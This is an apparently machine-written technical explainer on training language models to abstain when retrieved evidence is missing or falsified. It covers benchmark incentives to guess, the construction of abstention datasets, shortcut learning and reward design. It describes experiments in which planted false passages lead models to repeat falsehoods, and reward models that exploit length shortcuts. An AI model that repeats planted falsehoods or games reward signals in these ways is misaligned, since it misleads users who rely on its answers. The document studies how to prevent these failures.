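# Training language models to abstain when supporting evidence is missing or adversarially removed

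## When evidence is missing, and why language models answer anyway

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most of what it can state about the world comes from training, which adjusts its parameters (billions of numbers) to fit a very large body of text. Its parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can reproduce from those parameters alone. A user can also supply text with a question, such as a contract or a page of search results, and this text is called the context.

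Organisations that want answers from their own files usually automate this step with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever searches an archive for documents that look relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The retriever can return five documents on the right subject and still miss the decisive evidence, the passage that settles the question. Without that passage, the model should usually abstain, which means stating that the available information does not settle the question. Abstention differs from refusing a harmful request, where the model could answer but withholds the answer for other reasons. A model that abstained on every question would never give a wrong answer, but it would be useless. Abstaining when the context contains enough to answer is called over-abstention.

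*Bounding Hallucinations*, a post by Parcalabescu for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, illustrates the value of abstention by comparing two systems that each get nine answers in ten right. The first gives its one wrong answer in the same tone as the other nine, so a person has to check all ten. The second saves work by marking the tenth question as unanswerable from the documents, yet both systems score 90%. The score also doesn't show how a model reached its right answers. It may have read the document, recalled the fact from training, or picked up on a spurious cue such as the phrasing of the question. How it reached the answer may not matter much for a well-known public fact, but it matters a lot for what a supplier agreed to in a 2019 amendment, because that fact exists only in the buyer's files.

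### A contract with one clause missing

The same post gives a simple example of the problem. A buyer finds a defect in a delivery and sends the supplier a signed letter about it 15 working days later. Whether the buyer gave notice in time depends on one clause of the contract, which requires notice within ten working days of discovering the defect. The notice is therefore late.

Suppose the retriever misses that clause and returns another from the same contract, one that requires notice of a defect to be in writing. The signed letter meets this requirement. A model not trained to check for evidence will tend to apply the clause it was given, find the condition met, and answer that the notice is in time. The answer is wrong but looks well supported. Asking for a citation would not expose the error, since the model could accurately quote the clause it was given.

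Even without the ten-day clause or the full contract, the model has enough information to conclude that the file does not settle the question, because the question itself determines what an answer requires. To decide whether a notice came in time, one has to compare the time that has passed with a deadline. The question includes the 15 days that have passed, but the retrieved text contains no deadline. As Parcalabescu points out, a lawyer who read the same file without knowing which page someone had pulled would reach the same conclusion.

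This check works only when you can tell from the question what evidence is needed. If the retriever had returned the ten-day clause but missed a later amendment extending the period to twenty days, the file would still contain a deadline to compare against, and nothing in the text would reveal the mistake.

### Absent, false and conflicting evidence

Deciding when a model should abstain requires a definition of "enough" evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides one that has become a common reference point. A question $Q$ and a context $C$ form a pair with sufficient context if and only if some answer $A'$ is a plausible answer to $Q$ given the information in $C$. The definition deliberately omits the true answer, because a deployed system has no answer key and must judge sufficiency from the question and the documents alone.

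Joren and colleagues use "plausible" to mean an answer of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks for a birthplace. On a loose reading, the contract file passes, because "yes" is the right kind of answer to a yes-or-no question. Their informal version is stricter. It requires all the information necessary for a definitive answer, so the contract file fails. They also allow the model to combine facts, but not to invent links between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born, but the context would establish it if it also included the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

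One consequence is that a context can be sufficient and false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, argues that missing and misleading evidence are separate problems, and that a third, conflict between sources, needs its own treatment. Variations on the contract show why:

- The evidence is absent. The retriever misses the ten-day clause. The context is insufficient, and the model should abstain.
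- Something false has taken its place. The clause now reads "twenty working days" because of a typing error or a forgery. The context is sufficient by the definition above and leads straight to the wrong answer. Only information from outside the file could reveal this.
- The sources conflict. Two versions of the clause turn up, one with ten days and one with twenty, and nothing shows which is in force. Joren and colleagues count a contradictory context of this sort as insufficient, so abstention is again appropriate, ideally with a note that the documents disagree.

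Setiawan cites an estimate that roughly a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. A model that has learned only to check whether evidence is present can handle the first case, and perhaps the third, but the second requires checking whether the evidence is true.

### Why a guess scores better than a blank

One reason language models don't abstain more often is that guessing scores higher on average than leaving a blank. On a four-option multiple-choice question worth one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, while a blank earns 0. A free-form guess is much less likely to be right, but a blank still earns nothing, so guessing still has the higher average score.

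Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a general result. Call a grader binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p,$$

which beats the 0 for abstaining whenever $p > 0$. So whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are correct, abstaining is never the best response. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, right about once in 365 tries, is better than a blank.

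The effect on rankings can be large. For example, two models taking a test of a hundred four-option questions might both know the answers to 60. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gains ten points on average, and scores 70 while giving 30 wrong answers. A leaderboard that reports accuracy ranks the second model higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair-looking response that contains errors. They add that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because binary grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a clear answer. That incentive changes only if grading deducts points for wrong answers or gives credit for justified abstentions.

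This argument about incentives shows what a model that maximises its score would do, but not how much of any particular model's behaviour comes from benchmark scores. Preference training adds another pressure, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their preferences passes that bias on to the model. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces some kinds of false statement, including common misconceptions, so its net effect on guessing is less clear than that of exam-style scoring.

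### What models did without an instruction to abstain

Joren and colleagues measured the behaviour in models from 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 27B. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are dated, but the method is still useful. Human annotators labelled 115 pairs of question and context as sufficient or insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, reproduced 93% of the labels without seeing the correct answers to the questions. The team then used it to rate contexts from three question sets: 452 questions from FreshQA, whose answers change over time, and 500 each from Musique and HotpotQA, many of which require combining several facts. It rated about 77% of the FreshQA contexts as sufficient, compared with around 44% for each of the other two sets. A RAG system run on either of those two would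 therefore lack sufficient evidence for more than half the questions.

Adding retrieved documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is expected, since the documents often contain the answer. The rest is worrying, and Joren and colleagues suggest it occurs because any context at all raises a model's confidence, though they did not test this explanation directly.

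The clearest figures come from the pairs with human labels. This is how the models responded to the 52 pairs whose context was insufficient:

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 19.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 40.4% | 9.6% |

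Every model abstained more often than it gave any other type of response, a milder result than the paper's headline claim that models tend to give wrong answers more often than they abstain. With 52 pairs, one response changes a result by about two percentage points. The main prompt also didn't mention abstaining. It asked for an accurate and concise answer from the search results and required the response to end with "The answer is:", so some of the wrong answers may come from following that format.

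On the larger question sets, the leading models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context. Parametric knowledge explains much of this. Sometimes the context supplied one of the facts needed and the model supplied the other, and sometimes the question had only two possible answers. The automatic rater also made mistakes. A system that abstained on every insufficient context would therefore withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead fed the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence estimate into a simple statistical model that decides when to withhold an answer. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. How much the withheld correct answers matter depends on the use. A right answer from memory is fine for a trivia question, but in the contract case a right answer by luck is worth very little, because nobody could tell it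 from a wrong one without finding the clause.

### What changes when the prompt asks for abstention

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to abstain. Two studies from 2026 tried this and got different results when evidence was missing.

*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and asks the solver to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The designers intend the examples to contain everything a solver needs, so deleting one can make a question unanswerable while the rest of the puzzle looks the same.

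To find examples that matter, Majmudar and Filatova define a Question Damage Score. Let $F_{ij} = 1$ if example $j$ contains word $i$, and let $\mathcal{F}_r$ be the set of words from the examples that also occur in question $r$ or its official answer. The score of example $j$ is

$$D_Q(j) = \left|\{\, r : \text{some } i \in \mathcal{F}_r \text{ has } F_{ij} = 1 \text{ and } \textstyle\sum_{\ell} F_{i\ell} = 1 \,\}\right|.$$

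The score counts the questions that depend on a word found only in example $j$. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient language of India, only one example contains *hoti*, "is", and two questions depend on it. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles contain at least one load-bearing example. The experimenters made two altered versions of every puzzle, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the example with the highest score. In March 2026, they gave all versions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and told them to use only the supplied material and to write "N/A" for any question that the material could not settle.

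On the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained twice, Gemini six times and Claude thirty times. Most of GPT's and Gemini's abstentions were unrelated to the deletion, because the same model had also abstained on the original puzzle. Without those cases, the counts are 0 for GPT, 2 for Gemini and 21 for Claude. Claude's 21 split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), whereas one would expect more abstentions after targeted deletions if Claude were reacting to the loss of material needed to solve the puzzle. GPT's accuracy on the puzzles it attempted fell slightly, from 0.433 to 0.415, and only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. With no examples, the three models still got between 15% and 27% of the answers right.

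The problem may be less severe than the counts suggest. The score treats words as indivisible, so it can count a form as lost when a solver could rebuild it from parts that occur elsewhere. Some "unanswerable" questions can also be guessed. In the Pali case, one of the two damaged questions itself contains *hoti*, in a position where "is" would be a reasonable guess. The published counts are also of puzzles, while a deletion usually damages only some of a puzzle's questions, so they may miss a model that wrote "N/A" once and answered the rest correctly. Still, as a second check, Gemini compared each altered puzzle with the original and its answer key. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, it labelled an altered version unsolvable but scored at least as well on that version as on the original. It may have relied on memory of published puzzles or inference from related languages, even though it was instructed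 to use only the examples.

Setiawan tested much smaller models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), without training them further for the task. Each model received the same question with different sets of five passages. In the supportive version, every passage contains the evidence. In the missing version, the retriever ranked all five passages highly, but none contains the answer. The misleading version combines four passages that contain no answer with one in which a false answer replaces the correct one. For example, in a passage about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the name Tami Lynn becomes Anne Archer, and the text reads as smoothly as before. Setiawan took 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 500 from HotpotQA. Of these 1,000 questions, 532 allowed a clean swap.

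With a one-sentence instruction to abstain if the context lacks enough information, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing. With one false passage they answered 41.6% on average, and as many as 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. Setiawan compared this instruction with four alternatives:

| Procedure | Answered, misleading context | Answered, supportive context |
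|---|---|---|
| No rule about abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstention rule, then compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstention rule, then check passages against the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Relying on instructions alone therefore has two drawbacks. The instruction leads the model to check whether the context contains an answer, and a fluent false passage passes that check. Asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helps. The instruction also lowers the answer rate on good contexts by 12.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct. The last two procedures are safer against falsehoods but discard so many good answers that Setiawan presents them as diagnostic tools, not remedies.

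The 41.6% figure is a harsh measure of the models in one respect. The prompt told them to answer only from the provided context, so a model that repeated the planted name was following its instructions. No other passage contradicted the false one, and the models answered just 12% of these questions correctly without any passages. There is also no clean baseline without a hint that models could abstain, because every prompt, even the one with no rule, listed "abstain" as a permitted value in the required output format. Larger models may also behave differently.

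The near-perfect result on missing evidence is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the passages in that condition tend to contain no candidate answer. The linguistic puzzles and the contract are harder because the remaining text still seems to support an answer. The puzzles keep fifteen intact examples, and the contract keeps a written-form clause that the letter satisfies. An instruction that works when the text offers no candidate answer may do little in these harder cases.

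A crude attempt to train a model to abstain backfired. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 whose context was insufficient. On Musique, the trained model abstained on 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. HotpotQA showed the same pattern. They kept the saved version of the model with the most correct answers, which may have contributed because that criterion gives abstention no credit. The data probably mattered more. Only about 44% of the HotpotQA contexts were sufficient, so some 1,100 of the 2,000 training examples lacked the evidence. Only 400 of those were relabelled, and the other 700 or so taught the model to give answers that the context did not support.

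## Building training contexts that lack the decisive evidence

A training example for abstention pairs a question with a context that does not settle it, and carries the label "abstain". Joren and colleagues' failed attempt showed how easy it is to leave an answer as the label on a context that lacks the evidence. The opposite mistake, an "abstain" label on a context that still contains the answer, trains a model to over-abstain. Dataset builders therefore start from material whose evidence they already know, and either remove that evidence or ask something the text never answers. They do this once, before training, so the data is easy to inspect and reuse, unlike masks recomputed from the model as it trains.

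### Questions written to look answerable

The first version of SQuAD, a Stanford dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, included only questions that could be answered from the accompanying paragraph. A model could therefore do well by picking the phrase that best matched the question, without checking whether the text supported it as an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) tried to prevent this by adding questions that the paragraphs did not answer.

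SQuAD 2.0 combines SQuAD's existing answerable questions with 53,775 that cannot be answered from the paragraph they accompany. Paid workers received an article and wrote up to five such unanswerable questions per paragraph. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph on conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the treaty's name. A model that looks for the name of a law near the date will find the wrong one.

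Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested two ways of generating unanswerable examples automatically. One kept the question and swapped in another paragraph from the same article, chosen for its word overlap with the question. The other kept the paragraph and edited the question, replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms. The best of three models had an F1 score of 89.6 on data with edited questions, 83.0 with swapped paragraphs and 67.6 with human-written questions. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer and gives full marks for a correct abstention. Each model was trained and tested on the same kind of data, so the scores show how easy each kind of unanswerable example is to spot. They don't show which kind makes the better training set, and the models date from 2018.

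Human-written questions also only partly match the failures of a RAG system. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of the unanswerable questions by type. In 69, the worker had added a twist to the question, such as an antonym, a negation, a swapped name or a condition that nothing in the paragraph meets. Another 24 asked for something the paragraph doesn't supply, such as who discovered the plague bacterium when the text only links it to the Black Death. These most resemble cases where a retriever misses a document. The remaining 7 were answerable.

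### Removing a paragraph, a sentence or a phrase

When a RAG system lacks the evidence to answer a question, the question is usually unchanged and the retrieved text is insufficient. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces this with questions that take two to four steps to answer. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" requires identifying the first president (Sam Nujoma) and then his successor (Hifikepunye Pohamba). The answerable version of each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including the ones that support each step and distractors, which are similar paragraphs that don't help answer it.

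To make the unanswerable version, the builders pick one step at random and assemble 20 paragraphs again, making sure that none contains the answer to that step. If they pick the first step, no paragraph may mention Sam Nujoma, which also rules out a paragraph about his successor that names him. This produces about 25,000 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair have the same question, similar contexts and opposite labels.

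Searching for Nujoma's name finds every paragraph that contains it, including any that annotators failed to mark as evidence. Deleting only the marked paragraphs would be simpler but could leave those in. The search may still miss a paragraph that refers to him only as the country's founding president. One of the paper's authors judged 50 random examples, both answerable and unanswerable, and agreed with the label on 45.

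The removed evidence can also be much smaller than a paragraph. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) start with a claim and Wikipedia text that supports or refutes it. Software parses the text and deletes either a whole sentence or a part that the grammar doesn't need, such as a date, number, adjective or subordinate clause. For example, one claim dates the discovery of uranium-235 to 2005, and the evidence refutes it by giving the year as 1935. Without the words "in 1935", the sentence still reads naturally but can no longer refute the claim. Other deletions may leave enough evidence to judge the claim, so the shortened texts don't have reliable labels yet.

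Three annotators, told to ignore anything they already knew, judged whether each of 3,000 shortened texts still had enough evidence to check the claim. They found 2,225 insufficient. In 692 cases the deleted part was irrelevant to the claim, and in 83 the remaining text repeated the deleted information. Labelling every shortened text "insufficient" would therefore have been wrong for 775 of them, about a quarter. The error rate could differ in an unselected sample, because Atanasova and colleagues chose equal numbers of texts that three fact-checking models all labelled sufficient, all labelled insufficient, or labelled differently from one another.

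Annotating a whole training set this way would be expensive, so models did the labelling. A shortened text was used as an "insufficient" example only if two models, other than the one being trained, both judged it insufficient. On HoVer, a set of claims that require several pieces of evidence, adding these examples raised the F1 score for judging whether the evidence was sufficient from 58 to 75 for BERT, an older language model.

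When all three models judged a text insufficient, the human annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases, so few of these labels are wrong. But when all three judged a text sufficient, the annotators found 430 of 1,000 insufficient. Filtering by model agreement discards these examples, which are the ones a model can learn the most from.

### Filling the gap with related passages

When a context consists of several retrieved passages, the removed passage needs a replacement. The difficulty of the example depends largely on how closely the replacement relates to the question.

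In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) begin with a simple construction that they expect to fail. Half of the questions get only their evidence passages, and the other half get only random distractors. A model can then tell the halves apart by whether the passages match the question's topic, without checking whether any passage answers the question.

Their own method starts from questions with known evidence passages and uses five retrievers of different quality. One always returns the evidence, and one returns random passages. The others are BM25, a standard keyword search; an embedding search, which compares numerical representations of meaning; and an embedding search whose results another model reorders. The construction then goes as follows:

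1. Each retriever returns five passages for each question.
2. For each retriever separately, a random half of the questions become answerable examples and the rest unanswerable ones.
3. In an answerable example, any missing evidence replaces the lowest-ranked passages. In an unanswerable example, distractors replace any evidence that the retriever found. The other passages keep their order, and the total stays at five.
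4. The sets from all five retrievers go into one collection, without duplicates.

The same question can appear with several contexts, some sufficient and some not, and with distractors that range from irrelevant to closely related. Training then rewards the model for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and tested it on HotpotQA. It correctly identified 59.8% of unanswerable questions after training on the simple split, 62.3% with data from a single retriever, and 66.2% with the full method. The test contained 204 unanswerable questions, so the gap between the simple split and the full method is 13 questions, and they did not repeat runs to measure random variation. The overlap score for how well the model quoted the supporting evidence differed much more, at 45.4 for the simple split and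 70.4 for the full method. Mixed contexts seem to have helped the model find evidence more than detect its absence.

The most detailed comparison of replacement passages comes from law. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) wanted data for training reward models, which score other models' responses. They took 100 expert-written questions about the Criminal Charge Book of the Australian state of Victoria, each with one supporting passage. To make a question unanswerable, they removed that passage and the rest of its topic family, meaning every passage whose section number starts with the same two components. For example, removing section 5.7.3 also removes 5.7.11. They then filled the context with ten other passages. The result is called a hard negative when a retriever chose these passages for their similarity to the question.

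In one study, researchers built twelve kinds of context, seven with the supporting passage and five without. Four open models with 14 to 744 billion parameters answered every question with each kind of context, using only the passages supplied. An answer counted as ideal if a judge model rated it correct, complete and supported by the context.

| Other passages in the context | Ideal answers, supporting passage present | Correct refusals, supporting passage removed |
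|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | not tested |
| Neighbouring sections | 64.5% | not tested |
| Random | 64.0% | 95.0% |
| BM25 | 61.8% | 74.0% |
| Contriever | 57.5% | 76.8% |
| GloVe | 54.5% | 90.0% |
| Nomic | 57.5% | 73.8% |

Across all five versions without the supporting passage, the models correctly refused 81.9% of the time. They wrongly attempted an answer in 20 of 400 cases with random passages, but in 105 of 400 with Nomic's. Training on random contexts would therefore correct few of a model's mistakes, and testing on them would make the model look safer than it is.

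Franzone and colleagues explain the pattern by topic, since models can easily reject passages that are obviously unrelated. This fits every row except GloVe. Its passages were nearly as easy to reject as random ones, yet they hurt performance most when they appeared next to the supporting passage. If they were obviously unrelated, the models should have ignored them there too. The refusal rates also reflect some general caution, since the models attempted an answer only 81.2% of the time even when given the supporting passage alone.

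### When the answer survives the deletion

A stripped context needs checking before anyone labels it "abstain". The contract from the previous section can show why. Suppose that its passage on defects has four sentences:

1. The buyer must notify the supplier of a defect within ten working days of discovering it.
2. The notice must be in writing and must identify the delivery.
3. The supplier collects defective goods at its own expense.
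4. The supplier may reject as late any notice sent more than ten working days after discovery.

The question is again whether a notice sent after 15 working days was on time. An annotator has marked sentence 1 as the evidence, so a program deletes that sentence and labels the remaining text "abstain".

| Deleted | What remains about the deadline | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sentences 1 and 4 | Answer: late |
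| Sentence 1 | Sentence 4 | Answer: late |
| Sentence 4 | Sentence 1 | Answer: late |
| Sentences 1 and 4 | Nothing | Abstain |

The program's label is wrong because sentence 4 still gives the deadline. A model that reads the passage properly and answers "late" would be marked wrong, and training would push it towards abstaining even when the passage contains enough evidence to answer.

The general condition is simple to write down. Call a set of sentences minimal if it settles the question but no longer does so once you delete any one of them. Let $M_1, \dots, M_k$ be all the minimal sets in the context, and let $D$ be the set of deleted sentences. If the sentences do not contradict each other, the remaining context is insufficient exactly when

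$$D \cap M_j \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, k.$$

Here the minimal sets are $\{1\}$ and $\{4\}$, so the deletion has to include both sentences. When a question takes several steps, a minimal set contains several sentences, and deleting any one of them makes the set insufficient. In practice, the builder doesn't have a complete list of minimal sets, because annotators usually mark only one.

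Searching for the wording of the answer finds exact repetitions but misses text from which a reader can work out the answer. Suppose sentence 4 instead gave the example of a buyer who discovers a defect on Monday 1 June and must send notice by Monday 15 June. Deleting sentence 1 would then remove the words "ten working days", but a reader could still recover the deadline by counting the working days between the two dates.

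Weaker clues can also be enough for a model to answer, as Trivedi and colleagues found while choosing questions for MuSiQue. They took second-step questions, hid the name that linked them to the first step, and had models try to answer from the relevant paragraph and nine distractors. Only 26.5% of the questions were hard enough to keep. One question in an older dataset asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of a certain book. A model can answer it without working out who wrote the book if the context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel.

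Deleting evidence from the context also can't remove what a model remembers. When Atanasova and colleagues gave BERT claims from HoVer without any evidence, it still gave a verdict on 36% of them. Much of this came from cues in the claims' wording, and after training on examples without evidence, the figure fell below 1%. The remaining verdicts seemed to come from memory. For example, one model still rejected, without evidence, the claim that *The Times* is a website.

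The label "abstain" is still right in such cases if the task is to answer from the context. But a correct answer is then weak evidence of whether the context was properly stripped. A builder can rule out memory by first asking each question without any context and removing those the model gets right. Trivedi and colleagues filtered their first-step questions this way and dropped about a quarter. The builder has to repeat the check for every new model, because a larger one may have memorized more. Private files like the contract mostly avoid the problem.

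Hand checks show roughly how many labels are wrong. Besides the 7 in 100 for SQuAD 2.0 and the 5 in 50 for MuSiQue, *AGent* (2023), which describes an automatic pipeline for making unanswerable questions, reports 1 answerable question among 100 based on SQuAD and 2 among 100 based on HotpotQA. These samples are so small that 7 errors in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%. A low error rate also doesn't guarantee good training data, because pairing questions with random passages would give almost perfect labels but very easy examples.

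### When a model learns to spot the editing

Even with correct labels, a model may learn to detect edits to the context instead of checking for evidence. Suppose a builder replaces the deadline clause with the words "text removed" only in examples labelled "abstain". A model can then get every training example right by looking for those two words. In deployment, a retriever that misses a clause leaves no such notice, so this shortcut won't help the model abstain.

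Placeholders are the most obvious sign of editing, but there are others. Deleting text without replacing it makes insufficient contexts shorter on average, so a model can use length to decide when to abstain. Filling every gap with the same stock sentence is no better than using a placeholder. Atanasova and colleagues avoided substitutions altogether because any new word can itself affect the model, which makes it hard to attribute a change in the answer to the missing information.

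The way to expose these shortcuts is to give sufficient contexts the same marks of editing:

- For placeholders, blank out an irrelevant sentence with the same words and keep the label "answer". In the contract, this could be sentence 3, on who collects the goods. A model that now abstains is reacting to the placeholder.
- For length, delete an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, or fill the gap with real text. Zhao and colleagues keep every context at five passages and Trivedi and colleagues at 20 paragraphs, although the passages themselves can still differ in length.
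- For stock wording, put the same filler into answerable and unanswerable examples equally often.

Atanasova and colleagues controlled for word overlap in their training data. They took a sentence that shared many words with the claim but did not settle it. They used this sentence alone as an example of insufficient evidence and added it to the full evidence to make an example that was still sufficient, so a model could not reliably infer the label from word overlap with the claim.

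A more general test is to hide part of the input. If a model that sees only the context, or only the question, can predict the label better than chance, the data contains a shortcut. In SQuAD 2.0, the same paragraph usually comes with both answerable and unanswerable questions, so the paragraph reveals little about the label, but the wording of a question might reveal it. In MuSiQue, both members of a pair have the same question, so only the context could reveal the label.

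Trivedi and colleagues use this when scoring MuSiQue, giving a model no points for a pair if it misjudges either context. A model that sees only the question must give both contexts the same verdict, so it gets one wrong and scores zero. They also describe a model that sees only the context and can pick up traces of how the builders assembled the paragraphs.

Combining the two designs blocks both shortcuts. With two questions about the contract and two clauses, every clause is sufficient for one question and insufficient for the other:

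| Question | Context has only the deadline clause | Context has only the written-form clause |
|---|---|---|
| Was the notice in time? | Answer | Abstain |
| Must the notice be in writing? | Abstain | Answer |

Every row and every column contains one "answer" and one "abstain", so a model has to compare the question with the clause to be right more than half the time. Looking for signs of editing in either one alone doesn't help.

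The responses a model learns from can also contain shortcuts. Franzone and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of a better and a worse response. In pairs from unanswerable contexts, the better response was a refusal averaging 12 tokens (words or parts of words), and the worse one was an answer averaging 104. When a refusal was the worse response to an answerable question, it averaged 11 tokens and the answer 94. To keep the reward models from relying on length, they had a model lengthen the short responses. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the original legal pairs chose the better response 61.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for one trained on the rewritten pairs.

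Some of that gain may come from a new shortcut. The test pairs had gone through the same rewriting, which lengthened refusals that were the better response. According to the prompts that Franzone and colleagues published, it replaced refusals that were the worse response with invented answers, so refusals appear in the rewritten pairs almost only as the better response. A reward model that always preferred a refusal would get every pair from an unanswerable context right without reading the context, and few of the other pairs would lower its score. Detecting this shortcut requires test pairs in which the worse response is a long, well-written refusal to a question that the context does answer.

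## Losses and rewards that make abstaining pay

A developer can train the model on the correctly labeled contexts with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, every example includes the right response, and training makes that response more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Rewards let the developer set how much worse a wrong answer scores than an abstention.

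### Copying the right response

Supervised training needs a target response for each question $Q$ and context $C$:

$$y^*(Q,C)=\begin{cases}\text{the correct answer} & \text{if } C \text{ is sufficient,}\\ \text{an abstention} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the contract, the target is "late" when the file contains the ten-day clause, and a statement that the file gives no deadline when it doesn't. The model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each token of the target a probability $\pi_\theta$ based on the question, the context and the tokens before it. The loss is

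$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid Q, C, y^*_{<t}\right),$$

which falls as the target becomes more likely.

This loss doesn't account for the harm of a wrong answer. Suppose a model can't distinguish between certain contexts, 30% of which lack the decisive evidence. The loss is lowest when the model assigns abstention a 30% probability in each. If it then always produces its most likely response, it never abstains. A developer who wants more caution has to weight the examples differently or include more examples of abstention.

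Adding more abstentions to the training data may not make a model abstain much more often. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and answer multi-step questions, using 5,000 example searches from a stronger model. They replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples with ones that ended in abstention, and the trained models abstained on 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of test questions, respectively.

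### The break-even rule

Reinforcement learning can put a price on wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - L(1-p)$. Answering therefore beats abstaining when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for a wrong answer. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, which is why exam-style scoring favours guessing. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, credit this rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that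 can decline to decide.

Rewarding abstention, as some papers do, is equivalent to penalising errors. Adding $L$ to all three rewards and dividing by $1+L$ doesn't change which response is best, and gives 1 for a correct answer, $L/(1+L)$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A reward of 0.75 for abstaining therefore sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

The meaning of $p$ depends on how the developer scores answers to stripped contexts. If any correct answer earns a reward, $p$ includes the chance that the model guesses correctly or recalls the fact from memory. If only abstention earns a reward on stripped contexts, an answer can earn one only when the context is sufficient, so $p$ can't be higher than the probability that the context is sufficient.

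### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of the systems below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses and compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

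Take the contract without its deadline clause, and let abstaining earn 1 and any answer 0. The model produces eight responses, of which one abstains and seven guess. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{1-0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65, \qquad A_{\text{guess}} = \frac{0-0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38.$$

If one of the eight responses abstains and the other seven guess, the abstention gets a large positive advantage and each guess a small negative one. With four abstentions and four guesses, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight responses behave alike, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is harmless when all eight abstain, but a model that never abstains on stripped contexts can't learn to do so from this reward, because there is no abstention to reinforce.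 The prompts in these systems therefore usually offer abstention as an option.

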